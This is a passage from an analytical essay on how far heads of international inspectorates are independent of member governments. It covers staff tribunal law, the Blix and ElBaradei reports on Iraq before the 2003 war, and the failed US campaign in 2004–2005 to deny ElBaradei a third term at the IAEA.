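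When the League dissolved itself that same spring, it transferred the tribunal, with the same judges, to the ILO. The tribunal ruled on Bustani's case 57 years later. It was originally meant for the ILO's own staff, but when the World Health Organization needed a court in the late 1940s, the ILO opened it to other organisations. Morgan-Foster counts 59 organisations that now use it, with about 58,000 staff in total.

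The UN created its own tribunal in 1949 and was soon in a similar dispute. During the anti-communist investigations of the early 1950s, a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned Americans who worked for the UN in New York about their loyalty. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Trygve Lie, the Secretary-General, dismissed a number of them under heavy pressure from Washington. The UN tribunal awarded compensation in eleven cases, and in 1953 the Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay it. The United States objected, and the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether it could legally refuse to pay.

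The Court answered that it was not, by nine votes to three, in the International Court of Justice's *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954). It reasoned in four steps:

- The Assembly had set up a real court, because the tribunal's statute called its judgments "final and without appeal" and gave it power to overturn the Secretary-General's decisions.
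- A final judgment binds both parties. One party was the official and the other was the UN as a whole, since the Secretary-General signs employment contracts on its behalf.
- The Assembly is an organ of the UN, so the judgment binds the Assembly too.
- The Assembly's power over the budget does not change this, because it has "no alternative but to honour" debts that the UN has already incurred.

Some governments had objected that the Assembly could not create a body with the power to bind it. The Court pointed out that national parliaments regularly set up courts whose rulings bind them. It declined to treat the League's refusal to pay in 1946 as a precedent, because the League was then dissolving under different rules.

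Governments still kept a good deal of control. The International Court of Justice said that the Assembly could amend the tribunal's statute, provide for review of its future judgments or abolish it. The Assembly had already amended the statute on 9 December 1953, the day it referred the question to the Court. The amendment gave the Secretary-General 30 days to choose to pay compensation instead of reinstating someone whose dismissal the tribunal had overturned. It normally capped that payment at two years' salary. The original 1949 statute had already let the Secretary-General avoid reinstatement in exceptional circumstances.

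Morgan-Foster writes that since 1954 nobody has seriously questioned the power of staff tribunals to bind their organisations. Organisations that dislike a tribunal's rulings have found it easier to move to another tribunal. The Universal Postal Union left the ILO tribunal in 2021, after the judges had reinstated several employees whose posts it had abolished to save money. The International Fund for Agricultural Development left in 2020, complaining of inconsistent rulings, long delays and too high a standard of proof in disciplinary cases.

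International organisations cannot easily leave their staff with no court. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that an organisation's immunity from national courts depends partly on whether its staff have a reasonable alternative to them. A Belgian court later refused immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal appeals body was not independent enough. According to Gulati, the UN Human Rights Committee endorsed the same test in 2024 for a much larger group of countries. But officials who challenge their dismissal at the European Court usually fail. According to a Council of Europe summary, the court usually finds that it has no jurisdiction over a dismissal by an international organisation unless a member state was involved in the dispute or the organisation's own protection of rights fell short.

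### Functional immunity

Individual officials also have functional immunity, which means that national courts cannot try them, or hear lawsuits against them, for what they say and do as part of their work. If inspectors report that a factory has made a banned chemical, the factory's owner cannot sue them for defamation in a local court. Without this protection, a government could use its own judges to punish inspectors for a finding.

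The protection covers only official acts, so it does not help an inspector who causes a car accident on holiday. It exists for the organisation's benefit, and the organisation can generally waive it. Officials therefore depend on their employer to defend them. Tavadian lists the failure to assert staff immunities among the ways organisations undermine their own officials' independence.

Functional immunity protects a Director-General only in court, and governments have other ways to exert influence. A member state can lawfully vote against renewing the appointment. A government can also refuse the official a visa or freeze their bank accounts by executive order, as the United States has done to officials of the International Criminal Court, without starting a trial in which the official could claim immunity.

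Surveillance is a slightly different case, because states also promise to respect an organisation's premises and archives. A government that taps a Director-General's telephone or copies the secretariat's files may well be breaking that promise. But the Director-General has to discover the surveillance, and even then has no obvious court in which to sue. Staff tribunals hear claims against the employer, which is not responsible for the surveillance.

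### What an official can enforce

A dismissed official can realistically expect money, often after a long wait. *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute* (Kanth, 2026) covers the case of two deputy heads of the World Trade Organization whom its new Director-General decided in March 2021 not to keep. In February 2026, almost five years later, the ILO tribunal awarded each of them three months' salary, the full amount they had claimed. The WTO's staff regulations allowed it to end their contracts when its needs required it, so the dispute was only about compensation. Bustani had a stronger case because the OPCW had no such rule for its head, and he got his judgment within a year.

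An official can also insist on fair treatment before being penalised. According to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), the ILO tribunal did not rule on a former OPCW inspector's claims about the chemical attack in Douma, but awarded him €20,000 because the organisation had censured him without due process. For the head of an inspectorate, Judgment 2232 implies that members must state a specific charge and let an independent body hear the defence. This could protect a head more than compensation would, since it would force a government to produce evidence for accusations it might prefer to leave vague. But the judgment did not create the independent body, and unless an organisation sets one up in advance, a head may again have to seek a hearing after losing the post.

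The law does not guarantee that a head will stay in office. Once members have voted for a dismissal, the head has to leave, and a successor is likely to be in place before any court rules. The judgment's protection also rests on the head's fixed term and ends with it. Klabbers observed that other clashes between member states and heads of organisations usually fade, or end when the members decline to reappoint the head or the dissatisfied state leaves. He cited Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who did not get a second term as UN Secretary-General. If the OPCW's members had declined to renew Bustani's appointment in 2000, they would not have had to give a reason, and he would have had no dismissal to challenge.

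## Blix and ElBaradei before the Iraq war, 2002–2003

Two inspectorates searched Iraq for banned weapons in the months before the American-led invasion of March 2003. The IAEA, under the Egyptian lawyer Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for signs of a nuclear weapons programme. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. ElBaradei had succeeded Blix as head of the IAEA in 1997. Both men reported to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Britain maintained that Iraq was still hiding such weapons.

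The Security Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, by resolution 1284, to replace an earlier commission, UNSCOM. UNMOVIC had no treaty or member states of its own, and each of the Council's five permanent members could therefore block the choice of its head.

### How the Council chose Blix

Under resolution 1284, the UN Secretary-General appointed UNMOVIC's Executive Chairman, subject to the Security Council's approval. On 17 January 2000, after the Council failed to agree on any of 25 names, Kofi Annan nominated Rolf Ekeus, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Says 'No' to Ekeus*. Ekeus, a Swede, had led UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had called him "old wine in a new bottle". The United States and Britain supported the nomination, but Russia, China and France objected. They wanted someone more acceptable to Iraq, according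 to Crossette's *Annan Faces Growing Split* (2000).

American officials protested that Iraq should not be able to veto its own inspector. The Council never formally rejected Ekeus, but France's ambassador proposed Blix instead (Recknagel 2000, *Iraq*). All members accepted Blix, and Annan recommended him on 26 January. Iraq had no vote, but it could refuse to admit inspectors, and three permanent members treated that as a reason to choose someone other than Ekeus.

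William Hopkinson, a security expert in London, doubted that Blix would satisfy Washington for long. He told Recknagel that IAEA inspections in Iraq under Blix had resembled a "scripted ballet", while UNSCOM's had been more improvised and intrusive. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq every year before the Gulf War of 1991 without noticing a crash programme to build nuclear weapons. Blix's critics in Washington later brought this up repeatedly.

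### Staff, money and intelligence

Western governments had supplied much of UNSCOM's staff and money, and it lost the support of Russia, China and France after allegations that the United States was using it to spy on Iraq. The Council designed UNMOVIC to avoid these problems. Its staff were UN employees, paid from a small share of Iraq's oil exports under the UN's oil-for-food programme, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002). In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that, as far as the government knew, seven Britons worked for UNMOVIC full time, and that it did not have to tell London whom it hired (Hansard, 2002).

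Governments still gave UNMOVIC intelligence, but UNMOVIC did not share it with other governments. Only Blix and one other official, a general from New Zealand, received the material at first, according to the Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002), a summary of a talk by Blix. The two officials passed on what they considered valid to the inspectors who needed it.

The oil money also meant the United States could not threaten UNMOVIC by withholding dues, as it reportedly did at the OPCW in 2002. The Council kept control in other ways. UNMOVIC needed the Council's approval for its programme of work, and Blix had to consult a panel of 16 commissioners on his written reports.

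### The CIA inquiry

In early 2002, when the US government was also trying to remove José Bustani from the OPCW, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz asked the CIA to investigate how Blix had run the IAEA. According to Pincus and Lynch (2002), in *Wolfowitz Had CIA*, the CIA replied in late January that Blix had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear plants "fully within the parameters he could operate".

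Officials disagreed about how Wolfowitz reacted to the CIA's report on Blix. A former State Department official said he "hit the ceiling" because it gave him too little to use against Blix. An administration official said Wolfowitz was not angry and had found the CIA's assessment only lukewarm.

A government may reasonably check the record of someone whose judgement it must rely on, and Blix's record in Iraq was mixed. But Pincus and Lynch also described a less innocent motive. Iraq had not yet agreed to admit inspectors, and senior civilians at the Pentagon feared that it would, because inspections could delay or prevent a military campaign. A former American official said the hawks' nightmare was that inspectors would get in and "not find anything". Secretary of State Colin Powell and his department were more willing to accept inspections, partly to gain time to build a coalition.

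### What the inspectors found

In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last opportunity to disarm and demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. Inspections resumed on 27 November after a four-year gap. Blix and ElBaradei briefed the Council together on 27 January, 14 February and 7 March 2003.

| | 27 January | By 7 March |
|---|---|---|
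| UNMOVIC inspections | About 300, at more than 230 sites | More than 400, at more than 300 sites (figures of 14 February) |
| IAEA inspections | 139, at some 106 sites | 218, at 141 sites |
| Chemical and biological stocks | Large quantities unaccounted for | Still unaccounted for, no weapons found beyond old remnants |
| Al Samoud 2 missile | Possibly illegal | Illegal, 34 destroyed |
| Aluminium tubes | Consistent with rockets, inquiry continuing | Probably unrelated to enriching uranium |
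| Uranium from Niger | Too little information | Documents not authentic |

Blix (2003) criticized Iraq in his report *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, saying that it appeared not to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today". Iraq gave inspectors prompt access to sites, but its 12,000-page declaration was mostly a reprint of old documents and answered few of their questions.

Many of those questions concerned stocks that were "unaccounted for", a phrase easily misread as meaning that the stocks were known to exist. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. UNMOVIC had calculated that figure by comparing the two Iraqi accounts, and nobody had seen the bombs. Similarly, Iraq said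 it had destroyed its 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991 but offered no convincing evidence. Blix saw strong indications that Iraq had made more than it declared and kept some of it, and he warned that it "might still exist".

On 5 February Powell presented satellite photographs and other intelligence to the Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported that inspectors had found no such weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions. He told the Council not to "jump to the conclusion" that the missing 1,000 tonnes existed, but he did not rule it out.

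Blix also questioned one of Powell's examples. American analysts believed that trucks at a munitions depot were there for chemical decontamination, and that Iraq had cleaned up the site before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two satellite images of the site were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could have been routine. He also said his inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance when they were coming. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Challenge Washington Over Weapons Evidence* (2003) reported that 577 inspections in 11 weeks had failed to confirm the American claims.

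Blix ruled against Iraq on its Al Samoud 2 missile, which had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests when the limit was 150. Iraq tried to persuade him that the missile was legal, but experts from several countries unanimously concluded that it could exceed the limit. By 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles, including four training missiles, under UNMOVIC's supervision. Blix told the Council that this was not "the breaking of toothpicks", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003).

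### The tubes and the Niger documents

Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, which United Nations sanctions prohibited whatever their purpose. President Bush said in two major speeches that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for copying a conventional rocket. In January ElBaradei said the tubes fitted Iraq's explanation and would not suit centrifuges unless Iraq modified them, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003).

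ElBaradei went further in March 2003. Inspectors had studied designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and had interviewed Iraqi staff. They found that Iraq had first set the specifications for its aluminium tubes before 1987, by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the specifications. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

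Powell replied that a European country had examined the Iraqi order and found its tolerances at least 50 percent tighter than usual for rocket casings. That country's experts thought no unguided rocket could justify such precision. This was a fair technical objection, but Powell did not address ElBaradei's explanation, given just before, that the specifications were odd because committees had repeatedly revised a failing project. Both men agreed that the question should stay open.

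The uranium claim was easier to check. In January ElBaradei told the Council that he lacked information on reports that Iraq had tried to import uranium, and he asked governments for more. By March, several states had provided documents referring to a uranium sale by Niger between 1999 and 2001, and his staff had compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. The staff concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the documents were "not authentic". Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* noted that Britain and the United States had made the allegation. ElBaradei called these specific allegations unfounded and promised to follow up any new evidence.

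ElBaradei concluded that three months of inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Blix still could not be as definite about chemical and biological weapons, because a few barrels of agent are easier to hide than the buildings and equipment of a nuclear programme. He told the Security Council in March that the main remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

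### The American case against more time

Powell argued on 7 March that what mattered was whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm, not how many inspectors there were or how much time they had. Leaders who had made that decision, as South Africa's did when it gave up its nuclear weapons, would have led inspectors to the evidence. Instead, he said, inspectors had to look "under every rock", and Iraq made concessions only under threat of force. He thought the inspectors' own reports amounted to a "catalogue of non-cooperation".

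Iraq's record supported Powell. Blix's staff had compiled a 167-page document on unresolved disarmament questions, in which Powell's officials counted nearly 30 instances where Iraq had refused to provide credible evidence and 17 where earlier inspectors had caught it making a false claim. Powell said that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme. In 1998 Saddam Hussein had promised full access when he faced military action, and nine months later the inspectors had to leave. A cautious report could therefore help Iraq, because governments would assume that inspectors had found nothing because there was nothing to find, and would lose interest in forcing Iraq to comply.

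The inspectors accepted part of this. Blix said that strong outside pressure might well explain the good access, and ElBaradei said much the same about Iraq's recent cooperation. Blix had warned in his Washington talk of January 2002 that there would always be a "residue of uncertainty" about hidden weapons. Somebody faxed its summary to Wolfowitz on 17 January, shortly before the CIA delivered its report on Blix.

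Powell's argument is weaker as a way of judging what inspectors find. If finding weapons and finding none both prove that Iraq has them, no inspection can count in Iraq's favour. The comparison with South Africa also assumes that Iraq had something to hand over. If Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991 without keeping records, it could produce neither the weapons nor proof of their destruction, and would look much like a government that was lying.

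### Pressure during the inspections

As Blix prepared to retire in June 2003, he complained that Pentagon hawks had run a smear campaign against him. Dawn named Wolfowitz, Under Secretary Douglas Feith and John Bolton, who had told Bustani to resign, among the officials who distrusted Blix's inspections. Leopold's *Wolfowitz Sought To Undermine Blix* recounts that Blix also told the Guardian his relations with the United States had been mostly good, but that the administration "leaned on us" toward the end. It adds that officials had wanted more damning language about Iraq's weapons.

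This is Blix's own account, and the officials may have thought they were arguing about evidence. Between January and March, his reports became more favourable about Iraq's cooperation and more sceptical of American intelligence. The pressure was for the opposite, which suggests that he did not give in. He may still have softened or sharpened some of his wording to keep a government on his side.

There was also eavesdropping around the Council. Three weeks before the invasion, the British newspaper The Observer published a secret directive from the US National Security Agency ordering more surveillance of UN diplomats. In 2004 Clare Short, a former British cabinet minister, said that British spies had listened to Annan's calls in the same period and that she had read the transcripts. In *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*, Linzer (2004) recalled both cases and reported that American officials were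 searching ElBaradei's intercepted calls for grounds to remove him. Neither the directive nor Short's claim shows that anybody was listening to Blix, but an inspector in his position would have been unwise to assume that nobody was.

### What later searches found

The UN flew its inspectors out of Iraq on 18 March 2003, 11 days after Blix asked for months more for inspections. According to Blix's *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003), he presented UNMOVIC's work programme to the Council on 19 March, the day the war began, and the Council took no decision on it.

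The United States then ran its own search for weapons in Iraq. Its main search team, the Iraq Survey Group, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to make banned weapons again once sanctions ended.

Pomper wrote in *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* that American inspectors later confirmed ElBaradei's finding. Their confirmation is unusually strong evidence because they had full control of the country and strong reason to prove him wrong.

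Blix had claimed less than ElBaradei, so there was less to confirm. He was right that missing paperwork did not prove that weapons existed, but his January report had encouraged the suspicion that Iraq still had anthrax and VX, a nerve agent. Lynch (2003), in *Blix Downgrades Prewar Assessment of Iraqi Weapons*, reported that he was changing his mind that June. Blix said his inspectors' discoveries, which included 12 chemical warheads, "could have been the tip of an iceberg" but now looked more like debris. He had begun to give more weight to the testimony of Hussein Kamel, a former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, who said in 1995 that he had ordered the weapons destroyed. American and UN officials had doubted Kamel on this point for years.

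Powell was more accurate about Iraq's intentions than about its weapons. A government can hope to rearm and still have nothing for inspectors to find, but the danger would have been as urgent as Washington claimed only if Iraq already had the weapons.

### Independent findings and a war

Both inspectorates stood by their findings under pressure, and the war went ahead anyway. Blix and ElBaradei annoyed different governments as the evidence required. Blix reported that Iraq was evasive and made it destroy missiles it wanted to keep, and ElBaradei rejected documents that supported the American and British case. This is better evidence of their independence than the accuracy of their findings, since a head who wanted to please Russia, France and Germany might also have said in March that inspections were working. Blix told the Council that inspectors could rely only on evidence they could examine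 themselves and present in public, and he mostly kept to this.

Blix and ElBaradei also had some protection that Bustani lacked. The United States could not withhold UNMOVIC's income, and it could not easily have replaced Blix, because any successor would presumably have needed the Security Council's approval, and France, Russia and China each had a veto. Blix, who was 75 by June 2003, also had little need for another job. ElBaradei had less protection, because the United States contributed to the IAEA's budget and sat on the Board that would decide whether to reappoint him.

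Much of this protection came from the split among the permanent members. If all five had wanted the same answer from the inspectors, the veto that three of them held over Blix's successor would not have helped him. The Iraq case did not test whether inspectors could stay independent of the great powers as a group, which would be harder.

The mandate was the least secure part of the arrangement. Nobody dismissed the two heads or rewrote their reports, but the United States ended their inspections early by invading Iraq. An inspectorate can deny a government the confirmation it wants, and the United States and Britain never obtained the second Security Council resolution they sought before the invasion. But an inspectorate can't compel a government to act on its findings or wait for them. Blix retired at the end of June 2003. ElBaradei had more than two years left in his second term and wanted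 a third.

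## The United States campaign against ElBaradei's third term, 2003–2005

In September 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei announced that he wanted a third term as head of the IAEA. His second was due to end on 30 November 2005. The United States wanted someone else, because he had contradicted its claims about Iraq in 2003 and was now taking a more cautious line than Washington on Iran's nuclear programme. It only had to stop the IAEA's Board from reappointing him, without having him dismissed in mid-term as it had José Bustani at the OPCW in 2002.

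### The two-term rule

American officials at first objected to a third term on general principle. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that two terms were enough for the head of an international organisation, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Secretary of State Colin Powell on Iraq and Iran* (2004). He called this the "Geneva rule", after the Geneva Group, an informal club of the UN's largest donors, and admitted that organisations had ignored it "more often than not". A Western official familiar with the American position said that ElBaradei had done "a very good job" and that the objection was only about good governance, according to AFP's *UN nuclear chief seeking third term as new IAEA board meets* (2004).

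The idea of a two-term limit predated the quarrel with ElBaradei, and developing countries were the first to press for it at the IAEA. A draft resolution before the General Conference in 1990 proposed a maximum of two consecutive terms. Its complaint was that every Director General so far had come from one of two Western countries. The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) records the Board's response the following June. The Philippines argued that eight years was long enough to benefit from a good head and short enough to tolerate a bad one. France opposed any limit. The American representative praised the chairman's proposed appointment procedure and did not ask for a limit. The Board adopted the procedure without a term limit.

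The NZ Herald reported that a White House spokeswoman said in December 2004 that the United States had "always supported" a two-term policy. That is hard to reconcile with its silence in 1991, although Washington may have changed its mind after the Geneva Group adopted its policy. The developing countries had also changed sides, because one of their own now held the post for the first time and they wanted to keep him there.

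RFE/RL's *El-Baradei Set For Third Term As IAEA Chief* (2005) reported that many Board members favoured a term limit in principle but would not impose one on ElBaradei. Japan belonged to the Geneva Group, but its ambassador told AFP that "we can make an exception". *IAEA/March Board* (2009), a leaked cable from the US Mission to the UN in Vienna, reported that after ElBaradei had decided to leave, the European Union, the United States, Japan, Australia, Canada and several others asked the Board to adopt a formal limit. The EU pointed out that every UN specialised agency except the ILO had already considered one. Russia supported limits elsewhere but opposed this one, and its representative said privately that some in Moscow saw it as a criticism of past heads.

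For about nine months, ElBaradei was reporting on Iran to the same 35 governments that were deciding whether he kept his job. A term limit would also have prevented this awkward situation, because a head who cannot run again does not need their votes. But a government that wants to protect inspectors in this way would normally propose the limit for future heads, as these countries did in 2009, rather than for a sitting head whose reports it dislikes.

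### The search for a rival

The Board set 31 December 2004 as the deadline for nominations. The State Department had been sounding out candidates for months, and its first choice was Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister. Downer confirmed in mid-December that the Americans had asked him to run and that he had declined, saying he was happy with the job he had, according to Reuters' *Australia's Downer says 'no' to UN nuclear job*.

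The other names were two Japanese diplomats, two South Korean officials and Sergio Duarte, a Brazilian disarmament expert. The Japanese apparently refused. The IAEA was investigating undeclared or suspect nuclear work in South Korea and Brazil, which made their nationals awkward candidates to lead the agency. An American policymaker told Linzer of the Washington Post, "You can't beat somebody with nobody," but added that the government would try anyway. Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term* noted that the Wall Street Journal had claimed Washington had found a strong candidate who wanted the job, but ElBaradei was the only candidate when the deadline passed.

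Diplomats called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Pomper, in *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*, quoted one as saying that nobody would declare without support or win support without declaring. ElBaradei was still not guaranteed the post, even without a rival. Under the IAEA's published procedure, nominations would reopen if he failed to get two-thirds of the Board's votes. Washington could therefore try to defeat him first and find a successor afterwards.

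### The intercepted calls

Relations worsened in the autumn of 2004. Days before the American presidential election, a letter became public in which Iraq told the IAEA that it was missing more than 340 tons of high explosives that the agency had monitored before the invasion. The Democratic candidate, John Kerry, cited the letter repeatedly. According to The Washington Times (2005), officials of President Bush's campaign accused IAEA officials of leaking the story to influence the vote, and some hinted that ElBaradei himself was responsible.

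On 12 December, Linzer reported that the American government had dozens of intercepted telephone calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats, and that officials were searching them for grounds to remove him. Three officials who had read the intercepts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Some in the administration thought the calls showed bias because ElBaradei had tried to help Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others thought he was doing a diplomat's normal work. One official with access to the intercepts said the worst complaint was that he sounded "way too soft" on Iran.

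The State Department, the White House and the CIA declined to comment. The IAEA's spokesman said the agency had always assumed that governments listened in. American intelligence may have recorded the calls because it was monitoring the Iranians, which would be routine espionage, but it was unusual to search them for material against the head of an inspectorate.

Meanwhile, anonymous officials told reporters that ElBaradei had hidden damaging information about Iran from the Board. Arms Control Wonk's *Bashing ElBaradei Redux* (2004) describes one such claim, that he had known about Iranian purchases of beryllium, a metal with uses in nuclear weapons, and kept quiet. Officials told Linzer that such accusations were part of an orchestrated campaign, and nobody produced evidence of a cover-up.

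The administration was divided. John Bolton, the under secretary of state who had told Bustani to resign, was eager to remove ElBaradei. Powell doubted that removing him was worth the diplomatic effort, which the United States could instead use to persuade the Board to be tougher on Iran. Powell's former chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, later told Senate staff that Bolton had gone "out of his way to bad-mouth" ElBaradei, as Pomper reported.

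### The complaint about Iran

The American complaint about ElBaradei's handling of Iran deserves more attention than the leaks. Iran had concealed nuclear work for years, in breach of its safeguards agreement. ElBaradei reported the breaches but did not call them non-compliance. A formal finding of non-compliance by the Board would have sent the case to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions.

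In February 2005 John Carlson, the head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, gave American officials a paper that he had not cleared with his own government. The text appears in US Embassy Canberra's *NPT Envoy Ambassador Sanders Hears Australian Ideas to Prevent a Third Term* (2005), a cable that WikiLeaks released in 2011. Carlson argued that under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance and the Director General passes the report to the Board, so somebody in the secretariat has to judge whether non-compliance has occurred. He thought the Board would have found it very hard to disagree if ElBaradei had stated that judgement. Instead, Carlson argued, ElBaradei had called the question political and so turned a largely technical matter into a contest between blocs of governments.

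Carlson also objected to ElBaradei's statement that there was no evidence linking Iran's undeclared activities to a weapons programme. He argued that this confused the standard of proof, because a state can break its safeguards agreement without building a weapon. He also thought it was not ElBaradei's job to try to broker a deal with Iran.

ElBaradei replied that he had said plainly that Iran had "cheated" and was in breach of its obligations. He called the decision whether to report Iran to the Security Council "clearly a political assessment" for member states. In *Washington Post interview with ElBaradei* (Weymouth, 2005), he said that Iran had been a "black box" 18 months earlier, but that inspectors now had a fairly good picture of its programme and had seen its enrichment work frozen.

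This did not quite answer Carlson, who was asking for a finding, not a decision on what to do about it. In practice the two were hard to separate, because the finding would have triggered the referral. The Statute partly supports both men, since it gives both the inspectors and the Board a part in finding non-compliance. If ElBaradei avoided the word to protect negotiations, a diplomatic aim was shaping his reports, which is a fault in an inspector even when the aim is sensible. Carlson inferred this motive from the wording and did not prove it. He also had a personal interest in the matter, because Downer had nominated him to lead the agency's inspections, a post he had little chance of getting under ElBaradei.

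### Twelve votes

If every Board member voted, 12 votes were enough to block ElBaradei. The United States had one and needed 11 more. If abstentions were not counted, as when the Board chose his successor in 2009, every three abstentions would have lowered the number of votes needed to block him by one. With three abstentions, he would have needed 22 of the remaining 32 votes, so 11 could have blocked him.

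Carlson had discussed the vote count over lunch in Canberra on 9 February with Jackie Sanders, an American ambassador responsible for nuclear non-proliferation. He did not believe the United States could find the 12 votes. His colleague David Mason pointed out that 18 of the 35 members belonged to the Latin American, African or non-aligned groups, which had all endorsed ElBaradei. France, Germany and China also supported him. That left 13 governments besides the United States, which needed 11 of them.

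Britain, Canada and Australia, which all had seats, had already turned the Americans down. According to Arms Control Wonk, American diplomats had asked 15 countries for support and all had refused. "Everyone turned us down, even the Brits," a policymaker told the Washington Post in January. Even if the remaining ten had all joined the United States, ElBaradei would have faced 11 opposing votes, one too few to block him unless Britain, Canada and Australia abstained.

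Endorsements do not bind anyone in a secret ballot, and Carlson thought "anything could happen" in one. He suggested spreading word in Vienna that ElBaradei might lose, and "dredging up" failed aid projects to use against him. He said splitting the developing countries' bloc would require a candidate from one of them. Sanders claimed that enough governments to form a blocking third had been unwilling to support ElBaradei at some point in the past. Such a block was a real threat at the IAEA. Dalton (2009) reported in *IAEA Invites New Candidates For Post Of Director-General* that Yukiya Amano won a first ballot by 23 to 12 in March 2009 but fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority.

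### From postponement to confirmation

The Board postponed its decision at the start of March 2005. On 27 April the United States formally opposed reappointment, and according to JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition*, it now cited his positions on Iran and Iraq. This made it harder to maintain that the objection was only about term limits. Democracy Now!'s *White House Opposes Reappointment of IAEA Chief ElBaradei* (2005) reported that the other 34 members all supported him. The Board still postponed its decision until June because it preferred to appoint by consensus. One government could therefore delay the appointment, although it needed 11 others to block him.

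The delay did not help the United States. Bolton, whom officials described as the driving force behind the campaign, was leaving the State Department because Bush had nominated him as ambassador to the UN. David Albright, a former inspector in Iraq, told Nuclear Engineering International that with Bolton moving, people realised that opposing ElBaradei was "a losing venture". On 9 June, Condoleezza Rice, Powell's successor, met ElBaradei in Washington. Her spokesman then announced that the United States would join the consensus but still believed in a two-term limit, according to the US State Department's *United States Now Supports Re-election of IAEA Director* (2005).

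When reporters asked ElBaradei whether he had made a deal, he answered that he and Rice had not discussed his election, according to an IAEA transcript. Both sides would have had reason to deny a bargain, but the lack of votes is enough to explain the American reversal.

The Board reappointed ElBaradei by consensus on 13 June, and the General Conference approved him by acclamation on 26 September. JURIST's *IAEA chief approved for third term* reported that the Board had declared Iran in non-compliance only days before the Conference's approval. Carlson was right that Iran's conduct justified this finding. But governments reached it while ElBaradei was still in charge, which weakens Carlson's claim that ElBaradei's reporting was an obstacle to it.

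### Why Bustani fell and ElBaradei stayed

| | Bustani, 2002 | ElBaradei, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Time left in the term | About three years | A few months |
| Votes the United States needed | Two-thirds of yes and no votes, or 37 of 55 | Just over a third of the Board, or 12 of 35 |
| Abstentions | 43, not counted | No vote took place |
| Rival candidate | None | None |
| American allies | Most voted for dismissal | None joined the campaign |
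| Iraq | Before the invasion | After American searchers found no nuclear programme |
| Public standing | Little known | A favourite for the Nobel Peace Prize |
| Threat to withhold dues | Reported by several people | None reported |

The voting rule and the end of ElBaradei's term both favoured the United States in 2005, so neither can explain why it lost. It needed only a third of the votes to block him, instead of two-thirds. Because his term was ending, it could also end his tenure without giving a reason or risking a lawsuit, and it had a respectable principle to offer governments that wanted an excuse.

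So many OPCW members abstained in 2002 that about a quarter of the membership could have dismissed Bustani, which narrowed the gap between the two rules. Many developing countries allowed his dismissal by abstaining. In 2005, developing countries committed to ElBaradei early and as groups, which gave him 18 votes. If everyone voted, he still needed six of the other 17.

American allies held most of those seats, and their refusal is the best-supported explanation for the result. Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia had voted to dismiss Bustani, but three years later none of them would help remove ElBaradei. Linzer reported that Britain and others saw the campaign as revenge for ElBaradei's findings on Iraq. Robert Einhorn, a former American non-proliferation official, expected other countries to draw that conclusion whatever reasons the United States gave. His successor, John Wolf, said that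 campaigns others considered spiteful had made it harder to win support even where the United States had "quite legitimate and proven concerns".

Iraq may not have been the allies' main reason for keeping ElBaradei. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and ElBaradei supported their approach, so they might have kept him even without the Iraq war. The evidence fits both motives and does not show which mattered more.

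The lack of a rival probably helped ElBaradei, as diplomats on both sides said. But the OPCW's members had dismissed Bustani with no successor ready, and replaced him three months later. A challenger to ElBaradei had to declare by a fixed date and run against a popular incumbent, so his support was part of the reason he had no rival.

Any effect of ElBaradei's public standing on the outcome is conjecture. Linzer attributed the lack of fallout from Bustani's removal partly to the OPCW's low profile, and a government would have found it embarrassing to vote out a possible Nobel laureate. ElBaradei won the prize in October 2005, but no official is on record as having supported him because of his fame.

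Washington also fought less hard than it had against Bustani. Powell had approved Bustani's removal but had doubts about this campaign. The United States paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget. Pomper described this as possible leverage but reported no threat to use it. The United States may have held back because withholding money would have damaged the inspections it wanted in Iran.

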